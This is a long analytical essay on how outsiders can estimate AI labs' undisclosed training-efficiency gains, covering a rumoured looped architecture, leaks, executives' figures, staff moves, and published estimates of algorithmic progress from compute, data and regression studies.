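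In his reply, Pachocki complained of "confused reporting" but did not deny that Astra loops. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, points out that nobody at OpenAI has officially confirmed it either, and that the extra depth could come from ordinary layers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited how far it uses the looped design. That would amount to an admission, but it is Kahn's paraphrase, and Pachocki's own post contains nothing so direct. Raschka still thinks it highly likely that Astra loops in some form. That seems fair, since OpenAI would probably have denied it outright if it could do so truthfully.

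Depth here means the number of layers a token passes through before the model produces the next token. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, the data go through the middle two layers of a four-layer model three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. This looped model has a depth of eight, the same as an ordinary model with eight layers.

Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, which OpenAI has never published. The only public figure for GPT-4's depth is the 120 layers in the SemiAnalysis report. If that figure is correct, Astra's depth is between 60 and 240 layers, and any error in the leak would shift the range in proportion. Astral Codex Ten suggests two to four loops, and other outsiders thought three or four. Those who made the higher guess reasoned that a looped Astra probably has fewer distinct layers than GPT-4, but at least half as many. If its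 total depth is at most twice GPT-4's, it can't have more than four loops.

That limit holds only if the model loops nearly all of its layers. Raschka describes a 2025 research model with two initial layers, four shared ones and two final ones. With 32 loops, its depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. That is close to GPT-4's reported depth, but the model has only eight distinct layers. So a depth "within a factor of two" is consistent with anything from no loops to dozens.

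### What looping saves

A looped transformer saves memory because it stores one copy of the parameters and uses it several times. Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight model with three billion parameters, runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. About a quarter of its parameters convert tokens into numbers at the start and back at the end, and these don't loop. The layers therefore hold about 2.25 billion parameters. An ordinary model with 44 distinct layers would need 2 × 2.25 + 0.75 = 5.25 billion, so looping cuts the storage by 43%.

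It does not cut the arithmetic, which is about the same as for the ordinary 44-layer model in both training and use. The KV cache doesn't shrink either, because the intermediate results differ on each pass and the model has to keep both sets. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved its size but made the model worse.

The saving in memory is therefore not an efficiency gain in training compute. Measuring such a gain requires comparing looped and ordinary models that use the same compute. *SMELT*, a paper from September 2026 that Raschka discusses, did this with mixture-of-experts models. The researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice and made the layers narrower to offset the compute used by the extra passes. They then added experts to bring the parameter count back up. From curves fitted to these models, they estimated that the looped ones needed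 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss, a gain of 1.07× to 1.22×. A gain at the top of that range would be one of the small multipliers that Amodei says labs find all the time.

Kahn gives a much larger figure, writing that looped transformers have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, a gain of 2× to 10×, but he doesn't name the studies. They probably made a different comparison from *SMELT*, which held compute per token, parameters and cache roughly equal and so removed most of the advantages that a looser comparison would credit to looping. The gain also depends on scale. In the 2025 paper *Mixture-of-Recursions*, an ordinary transformer beat the looped versions at the smallest size tested, and the looped versions caught up or moved ahead only at larger sizes, which were still far smaller than Astra.

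An analyst who accepts everything Pachocki wrote could thus defend a gain of 1.07× or one of several times that. Raschka thinks Astra owes its performance mainly to better training recipes and data, and calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak". If he is right, the leak concerned one of the less important secrets. A recipe for mixing and cleaning data is harder for sources to describe and reporters to explain than a loop is, so leaks probably give outsiders a distorted picture of where a lab's efficiency comes from.

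### OpenMythos, a reconstruction without a leak

Five months before the Astra report, an open-source project called OpenMythos proposed a looped design for another closed model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) describes a full reconstruction in code, in which a first group of layers runs once, a middle block runs up to 16 times and a final group runs once. The middle block is a DeepSeek-style mixture of experts that can choose different experts on each pass. A compressed cache, also borrowed from DeepSeek, reduces memory use.

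This is more specific than anything in the public accounts of Astra, but it is much weaker evidence. Specific details make a leak more credible because someone without access would struggle to guess them correctly. These details come from published research, and nobody with knowledge of Mythos appears to have contributed, so they show only what Anthropic could have built.

The project presents its design as a falsifiable hypothesis, but outsiders have few ways to test it. If a model uses looping, estimates of its size based on price should differ from estimates based on its recall of rare facts. Outsiders could look for that mismatch, though it has other possible causes. In small experiments, looping improved multi-step reasoning but hardly changed how much a model had memorised, which supports the idea behind the test.

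The project cites a looped model with 770 million parameters that matched an ordinary one with 1.3 billion on the same data. It needed 41% fewer parameters, but looping adds compute, so the result is easy to misread as a training gain. If all of its layers loop, its compute per token is roughly 0.77 × k, where k is the number of loops, against 1.3 for the ordinary model. It would need about 18% more compute at two loops and more than nine times as much at 16. The design could make sense for a lab that is short of memory, but it would count as a loss in training efficiency.

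The Astra report in September was about a different company, so it did not show that OpenMythos was right either. At most, it makes looping more plausible for large models in general.

### Executives' figures

Chief executives can know the real numbers, so they score as high as anyone on closeness. But they choose which numbers to mention, usually for a reason. The best-known example is from Amodei's essay on DeepSeek. He recalled that in 2020 his team had estimated the gain from better algorithms at about 1.68× a year, and said the pace had probably sped up a lot since. "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year," he wrote.

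The essay argued for export controls on chips, which many people doubted were working after DeepSeek released its cheap model. A high rate of progress helps to answer those doubts because it makes the low cost less surprising. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one that is ten months older at a third of the cost. At 4× a year, costs should fall by a factor of about 3.2 in ten months, so the Chinese lab is on trend. At 1.68× a year, they should fall by a factor of only about 1.5, so the Chinese lab is about twice as efficient as expected. Amodei therefore had a reason to prefer the higher number, and he gave no data with it, though this doesn't make his guess wrong.

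It is also unclear what the 4× covers. Amodei noted that the older figure left out efficiency and hardware, which suggests that the newer one includes them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (v2), a blog post from February 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the operations one can buy per dollar rise by about 30% a year. If Amodei's number includes that, the part due to better methods is 4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1× a year. The same post suggests that there is further double counting. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips and finds that the larger cluster runs at only 40%. If its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, the lab may record a 1.5× multiplier. Anyone who also counts the new chips as extra compute has counted the same improvement twice.

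The post's other objection is less convincing because it applies Amodei's guess about the current rate to all seven years. At 4× a year, seven years of progress would come to about 16,000×, which the writer dismisses as absurd. Five years at 1.68× and two at 4× would come to about 210×. The writer anticipates this reply and insists that Amodei must believe in at least 3,000×, but nothing in the quoted passage requires that. The writer has no experience of training language models and admits to being confused about what Amodei meant. That confusion is probably justified, because Amodei did not define the number.

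Suppliers' remarks can be less precise than they sound. Raschka mentions that Huang said Astra was trained on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. To estimate the training compute from this, an analyst needs the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Fan's claim about GPT-4 suggests a speed of about 1.4 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, the rate needed to perform 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days on 2,000 chips. At that rate, 100,000 chips would perform 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

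Fan's claim was promotional, though, and Huang did not say how long the run lasted. It is also unclear whether he was counting individual GPUs or NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell "superchips", which contain two GPUs each. If the run took between 30 and 120 days and used either 100,000 or 200,000 GPUs, the estimate ranges from about 3.6 × 10^26 to 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of eight.

### Hiring, departures and lawsuits

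Staff moves are more public than training runs and often reveal what a lab is working on. Job adverts do this most directly. In a 2026 advert, OpenAI said the work would include preparing for the possible loss of its ability to monitor its models' written reasoning. The advert shows which problem the company was planning for, but OpenAI would have had reason to post it whether Astra looped twice, four times or not at all.

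Purchases can be read in the same way. According to press reports that Raschka cites, OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful attempts at a task. The Macs would give the model a real operating system to practise on, with its clicks and keystrokes graded by whether the task succeeded, while the training itself would run on other hardware. Astra turned out to be especially good at operating a computer. An observer could have guessed that direction from the purchase, but not how good the model would be or how much compute its training took.

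A lab that hires a group of researchers from its rivals gains some of their know-how. In mid-2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new superintelligence lab. Mark Zuckerberg's memo introducing them, which the press soon published, described what each had done. Trapit Bansal had worked on reinforcement learning for OpenAI's reasoning models, Jack Rae had been a technical lead on pre-training for Google's Gemini, and Joel Pobar had worked on inference at Anthropic. An analyst could tell from the memo that Meta wanted help with reasoning, pre-training and inference, and that it now employed people who had worked on them at three competitors.

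We can't calculate an efficiency multiplier from the list of hires. Suppose one of the new researchers knows a method that made OpenAI's training twice as efficient as published methods. The hire adds nothing if Meta had already found the method. Otherwise, the gain could be anything up to 2×, because the method may work only with OpenAI's data or software. Meta would also need time to test it at scale. Researchers also move in both directions, so a lab can gain one method while a competitor learns another from it.

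Trade-secret lawsuits look more promising, since a company has to tell a court what it has lost. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI, accusing the company of hiring xAI's staff to obtain its secrets, including source code and methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. In early 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had alleged too little misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it.

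A trade-secret complaint contains allegations from a party with an obvious interest in the outcome. The law protects only information that is valuable because it is secret, so the plaintiff has to argue that the stolen material was worth a lot. xAI's filing may be good evidence that the company thinks it has methods worth protecting, but it doesn't show that those methods are better than OpenAI's. Courts usually seal the technical details that would help an outsider compare them.

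Departures are even harder to interpret, because people leave for money, after arguments or because they are tired. Former employees also know less than they may seem to. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, criticised the company over Astra, but said his criticism applied only if The Information's report was true. He was reacting to that report, so his comment is not further evidence that Astra loops.

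Know-how can also leave a lab without a visible staff move. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The public learned of the theft only in July 2024. Until then, an analyst who assumed that only OpenAI knew its unpublished methods could have been wrong, and no job change or court filing would have suggested it.

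## Measuring how fast published methods improve

Published methods and data get better every year, so a new model usually needs less training compute than an older one with the same score, even if its developer has no secrets. Only the part of the gain that exceeds this public progress is hidden. If public progress divides the compute needed for a given score by g each year, and t is the number of years between two models, then

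hidden gain = measured gain / g^t

Suppose a closed model looks 20 times as efficient as an open-weight model released a year earlier. If published methods became 3 times as efficient over that year (g = 3), the hidden gain is almost 7×. With g = 10 it is 2×, and with g = 20 there is no hidden gain. Researchers have published values of g below 3 and well above 20.

For some time, the usual estimate was that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold per year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls canonical. Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction over the whole period. Their data end before reasoning models appeared and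 exclude post-training, so the estimate describes an earlier period, but most later estimates start from it or dispute it.

### The least compute that reaches a given score

The simplest way to estimate g is to fix a score and track how the training compute needed to reach it falls. An analyst lists, in order of release, the models that reached the score and keeps each one that used less training compute than any before it. A line fitted to these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly rate of decline. If the lowest compute falls from 2 × 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in 18 months, a 20-fold drop, then g is 20^(1/1.5), or about 7.

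MIRI estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score fell for models from 2023 to 2025. It used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's average of several benchmarks. The median rate across score levels was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the levels with better data was about 60×. MIRI's analyst treated both numbers with caution and expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2× and 200×.

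The method can give implausibly high rates at individual score levels, because if the first model to reach a score used a lot of compute, the next model to reach it appears to show a large efficiency gain. At one score level the rate was 30,000× a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute, though training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Epoch AI points out that, by the same method, GPT-5's fivefold compute saving over Grok 4, released a month earlier, would mean a rate of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

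Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, thought that inefficient models explained the whole result. He argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency, and that without them the rate would look like earlier estimates. When the analyst reran the calculation without either model, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but pointed out that this was a large fall in the weighted average for removing what was probably one influential data point.

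Errors in the compute estimates matter more here than in most statistics because the method keeps only the lowest figure. If someone underestimates a model's compute, that model is likely to set the record. An early version of MIRI's analysis gave an improvement of about 200× a year, until the analyst found that the compute figures for a couple of small models were wrong.

MIRI's number also measures only catch-up, meaning how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. Followers have advantages that the first lab lacked, because they can train on the leader's outputs and they know that the goal is achievable. An analyst who used 20× as g would count the effect of these advantages as progress in public methods, and would find very few hidden gains.

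### Fitting capability to compute and date

The other method uses all the models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first puts them on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Fitting the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks gives each model a single capability number, so the researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65.

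They then assume that

capability = k × ln(C) + b

where C is the training compute, k is the amount that capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k they needed models trained with the same recipe at different sizes, and they had enough data for only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model, and among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

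The estimated rate depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives k = 0.20 and a rate of 4×, while Llama 3.1 alone gives k = 0.12 and a rate of 20×. A rough calculation shows why. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. If compute had been the only cause, it would have had to grow by a factor of e^(0.55/k) a year, which is 26× for the average k. Frontier training compute grew by about 4.2× a year, according to an Epoch AI figure that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites, so methods and data have to account for the remaining 6×. The same calculation gives 16 / 4.2 ≈ 4 for k = 0.20 and 98 / 4.2 ≈ 23 for k = 0.12. Because k is in the exponent, a modest change in it changes the result a lot, and its value is estimated from twelve models from one company. The researchers distrust the value from Llama 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it.

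Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper also treated all labs as having equally good methods at any given date, which could make k wrong. If the labs with the best methods also tend to train the largest models, the fit will attribute some of the benefit of better methods to compute, making k too high and g too low. If the biggest spenders have the worst methods, the error goes the other way. Parker Whitfill, an economist of AI progress, made this criticism in 2025. He argued that the bias could be large in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the paper's estimate. If that reduction applies to the exponent, as it does for most growth rates, 3× a year becomes 3^(1/9), or about 1.13×. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

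Estimating k within families of models avoids Whitfill's problem, but it leaves very few models to estimate it from.

### How far the estimates spread

The table shows the main estimates that use one of these two methods. It includes another 2025 estimate, by Whitfill with Snodin and Becker. The ranges aren't strictly comparable because some are statistical confidence intervals, some show how results varied between groups of models, and MIRI's is a personal judgement.

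| Estimate | Method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly a fitted model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Fitted model | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Fitted model | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| The same paper's cross-check | Least compute for a given score | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI | Least compute for a given score | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |

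A chart of such estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter has error bars running from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is 10×, and he puts an 80% chance on the true figure being between 2× and 50×. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

He still thinks that "several times a year" is a safe estimate, partly because the different approaches agree on it and partly because individual cases support it. For example, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The way older GPT models' MMLU scores rise with compute can be used to estimate how much compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The result is an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. But the agreement between approaches is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates use many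 of the same models and the same uncertain compute figures.

These estimates have two known errors, which bias them in opposite directions. Developers increasingly train towards popular benchmarks, which makes later models look more efficient than they are in ordinary use. The estimates also capture post-training poorly, because labs publish little about how much compute it uses. Ho and Berg estimate that the first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic's safety policy includes an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training but gives no reasoning for it.

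These numbers also differ from the g in the formula, which is the pace at which public methods improve. The data behind them include closed models such as GPT-4, Claude and Grok, so the estimates already contain some hidden gains. Dividing by such a rate removes part of the gains the analyst is trying to estimate.

If g is anywhere from 2 to 50, a closed model that looks 20× more efficient than an open-weight model released a year earlier could have a hidden gain of 10×, or it could be 2.5 times less efficient than public methods would now allow. If the open-weight model was released only six months earlier, g^t runs from about 1.4 to 7, which reduces the uncertainty from a factor of 25 to a factor of 5. Choosing a recent model for comparison therefore narrows the estimate more than another attempt to refine g.

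### Adding up the known methods

Neither observational method shows which innovations produced the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers mostly at MIT, tested innovations experimentally. The researchers took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

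Most of the parts made little difference. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range, and doing it before each block instead of after gave a 1.87× efficiency gain. Replacing the older optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) with a modern one also gave 1.87×. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function in the feed-forward parts gave 1.17×. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed the result by less than 5%.

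The innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than 10× in total. For innovations that are hard to test in small models, such as mixture-of-experts designs, they used other papers to estimate a further gain of less than 10×. In small models, the known innovations therefore explain under 100× of the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

Multiplying the gains measured for separate improvements overstates their combined effect. When the researchers replaced four modern components with older ones at the same time, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.43 predicted from the individual results. For the move from the older LSTM design to the modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 16.7×, but the measured gain was 6.3×. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it performs worse than it did in a Model T because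 the other parts no longer suit it.

The compute multipliers that Amodei describes may overlap too. Without overlap, two gains of 2× and one of 1.2× would multiply to 4.8×. If they overlapped as much, on a logarithmic scale, as the gains in the LSTM comparison, they would come to about 2.8×, and if they overlapped as much as the four newer parts, only 1.4×. A lab that measured each gain on top of the others would already have accounted for the overlap, but outsiders rarely know how a lab measured its gains.

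Published claims need a similar discount. The MIT researchers found that papers proposing an innovation reported significantly larger gains than either later papers comparing several innovations or the researchers' own experiments. An analyst who multiplies the advertised gains of every published trick will set the public baseline too high and overlook a real undisclosed gain.

### Gains that grow with scale

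That left a large gap between under 100× and 22,000×, and the researchers looked for it in scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to each. With 1.9 as the loss that no amount of compute removes, the fits were

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's exponent is larger in size, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute each needs gives the transformer's gain over the LSTM:

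gain ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−6) × C^0.388

where C is the transformer's compute. At 10^15 FLOP this gives 6.2×, and at 3 × 10^16 it gives 23×, close to the measured values of 6.3× and 26×. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the paper takes as the 2025 frontier for notable models, the gain is roughly 10,000×. Doubling it for a mixture-of-experts design gives around 20,000×, near the paper's own total of 21,400×.

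The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting the 2020 scaling laws, which implied that developers should use most of any additional compute for more parameters and relatively little for more tokens. Under the Chinchilla law of 2022, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. For the same compute, the newer rule gives about 52 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, instead of 175 billion and 300 billion. The gain from this correction was small for small models, but nearly 10× at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

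Up to 2023, these calculations account for a gain of 6,930×, or 2.23× a year, out of the total 22,000×. About 90% of the explained gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the two scale-dependent changes. The unexplained factor of about 3 could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or many smaller innovations.

The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTMs less than 10^17, so the curves have to hold for five more orders of magnitude. When the researchers made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the curves matched to their measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the 2023 total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The central figure in that check is 3,360×, about half of the 6,930× in the paper's abstract. Better-tuned LSTMs could also narrow the gap with transformers, since few people have tried to scale LSTMs and researchers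 took years to find the right settings for transformers.

The 6,930× figure is therefore uncertain, but the fourfold growth in the transformer's advantage is well supported because it falls within the measured range.

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured pace of progress depends on the baseline. If a lab trained ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and never changed its methods, its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at about 2× relative to an ordinary dense transformer. Much of the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues found may therefore come from labs scaling up two old ideas.

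The same effect can be mistaken for a secret method. Suppose a published design has a 3× advantage over an older one at 10^24 FLOP, and the advantage grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's did. At 10^26 FLOP it would be about 18×. An analyst who tested the design only at 10^24 FLOP and assumed a constant 3× would find an unexplained 6× gain in a closed model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The analyst might attribute the gain to a hidden algorithm, although the lab had only used the published design with more compute.

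That example probably overstates the effect for current models. In the MIT experiments, changes made to the transformer since 2017 helped about as much at every scale tested, so a gap of 6× would require another innovation as unusual as the transformer. However, the largest models tested had 29 million parameters, and the researchers left the scaling of mixture-of-experts designs to future work. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

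### Gains from better data

The observational methods lump together all progress that doesn't come from compute, so they can't separate better algorithms from better data. Ho thinks the best argument that data is the main source of progress is Beren Millidge's *most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

The most direct test is *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site. It used one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The experimenters trained combinations of the two from scratch with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by 12×, and switching from the 2019 recipe (GPT-2's) to the 2025 recipe (that of OLMo 2, an open model)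 cut it by 3.7×.

The 2019 text consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to recognize pages that improve a model. Anyone can download both, so this 12× improvement is public progress, and a closed lab's data count as a hidden gain only if they do better.

Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, so the gains overlap, much as those from architectural changes did in the MIT experiments. The experimenters call the two mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But that regression used models trained at a single compute budget, so it doesn't show that the compute savings multiply.

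A cruder comparison gives a similar rate. Nanochat, a small open project, costs about $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost around $43,000 to train seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600× drop into 6× for cheaper hardware, 2.5× for better use of the chips, 5× for better learning algorithms and 8× for better data. The split is guesswork. Only the last two factors reduce the number of operations, and together they make 40×, or about 1.7× a year.

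Even the 2.5× may be too high. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the essay, lists the percentage of peak chip speed that large training runs achieved. It was 30% for a 2019 system and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025, with a high of 55% in between.

These experiments were all run at a far smaller scale than a leading lab's models, and the advantage of clean data may shrink as models grow. A small model has less capacity, so junk text hurts it more than it hurts a large one. Leading labs also train on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla law recommends. A lab that filtered its text very strictly would run out and have to repeat it, which tends to work worse than using more text of lower average quality. At scales of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, a large comparison that the MIT researchers cite found most common web datasets within 3× of one another, although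 its creators claimed 10× for their own dataset.

The public experiments leave out synthetic text, material written by paid experts and reinforcement learning environments, which are the kinds of data that leading labs spend the most on. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

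If a closed model is 4× more efficient than public methods allow, the cause could well be a better training set rather than an unpublished algorithm. The gain would still be hidden, since outsiders can't copy the data, but rival labs might be able to buy something similar. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. A gain from such suppliers can look large when a closed model is compared with an open-weight one, but disappear when two leading labs are compared.

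## Separating one lab's advantage from public progress

If a closed model looks more efficient than public methods allow, the extra efficiency could come from the lab's methods or be particular to that model. Comparing many models from many developers helps to separate the two, because a lab with better methods should beat expectations repeatedly. The comparison requires a training compute figure for every model, and for closed models those figures are estimates made by outsiders.

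### Estimating a closed model's training compute

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, the best method is to count operations with 6 × N × D, using the active parameters as N. An analyst who doesn't know N or D can start from the hardware instead:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves in practice, typically 30–50% for large training runs.

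OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is a useful example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The low end of each range gives

40,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP

and the high end gives about 7 × 10^26, with a midpoint (on a logarithmic scale) of about 2.6 × 10^26. Even the utilisation is debatable. In an analysis of training runs on the H800, a variant of the H100, Epoch AI assumed only 15–35%, which would lower both ends of the range by 30–50%.

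The third method needs only benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes models with known compute and fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score, and takes the median as its estimate. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of known models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, because the method treats an unusually efficient model as one that used more compute.

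For GPT-4.5, the benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the midpoint from the hardware method. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for several closed models and the evidence for each.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Hardware and training time |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Anthropic's remarks on cost |
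| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements |

The database uses a different set of labels, each with a 90% range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31, so the top of a speculative range is almost a thousand times the bottom. Epoch AI's guide gives the GPT-4 estimate as an example of "speculative", since that estimate relies on second-hand reporting.

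Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which followed Grok-3 in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warned of "significant uncertainty" because xAI's statements were vague. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI put the run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and called it the largest known.

### A regression across 809 models

Mertens and colleagues combined compute figures like these with MMLU-Pro scores to estimate how efficient each developer is. Their models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they fitted

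log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

The period term is the same for every model released in one of three periods, so it captures progress that all developers share. The developer term is the same for every model from one developer, so it captures the "secret sauce" in the study's title. The remainder is specific to each model.

These terms are in log-odds, and an analyst wants a compute multiplier. Multiplying a model's compute by M adds 0.789 × log10(M) to its log-odds, so an effect of size e is worth the same as a multiplier of

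M = 10^(e / 0.789)

Mertens and colleagues do not give a multiplier for every lab in their text, but readers can calculate one from their table of coefficients by dividing each effect by the slope, 0.789, and raising 10 to the result. The period effect for the latest models, compared with the earliest, is 0.692, which gives 10^0.877, or 7.5×, for shared progress. That is about 3.5× a year, close to the usual estimate of the pace of public methods. Microsoft's developer effect of 1.407 gives 10^1.783, or about 60×. The ranges below hold the slope fixed.

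| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Efficiency relative to small developers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60× | 37× to 99× |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13× | 0.2× to 950× |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10× | 0.2× to 550× |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9× | 0.2× to 380× |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6× | 2× to 19× |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5× | 1× to 23× |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2× | 0.6× to 8× |

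For OpenAI, the 95% range of the effect is 0.805 ± 1.96 × 0.692, or −0.55 to 2.16. Converted to efficiency, this range means OpenAI could be anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to 550 times more efficient. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise, so the study provides little evidence about the three labs whose secrets people most want to measure.

The main reason is probably that these labs have few models in the data, and all of them are far larger than a small developer's. Comparing the two groups therefore depends on the slope holding over several orders of magnitude of compute. The slope has a standard error of 0.192, and if it were one standard error lower, at 0.597, the same OpenAI effect would correspond to 22× instead of 10×. The effect itself would probably rise too, because a flatter slope attributes less of OpenAI's high scores to compute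 and more to its methods.

### Choosing whom to compare

The baseline is also a problem because small developers may not use the best published methods, so a lab could outperform them without any secrets. Mertens and colleagues found training-data sizes for 211 base models, which together with their adapted versions account for 770 models on the public leaderboard they used. They assigned each adapted model its base model's token count, so the baseline partly reflects how well hobbyists and small companies adapt other people's models.

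An analyst looking for hidden gains would do better to compare a closed lab with a strong open-weight developer. Subtracting DeepSeek's effect from OpenAI's leaves 0.523, a 4.6× efficiency advantage for OpenAI. Subtracting Meta's leaves 0.270, or 2.2×. By the same arithmetic, Microsoft is almost six times as efficient as OpenAI, but few people would attribute that gap to better undisclosed methods at Microsoft.

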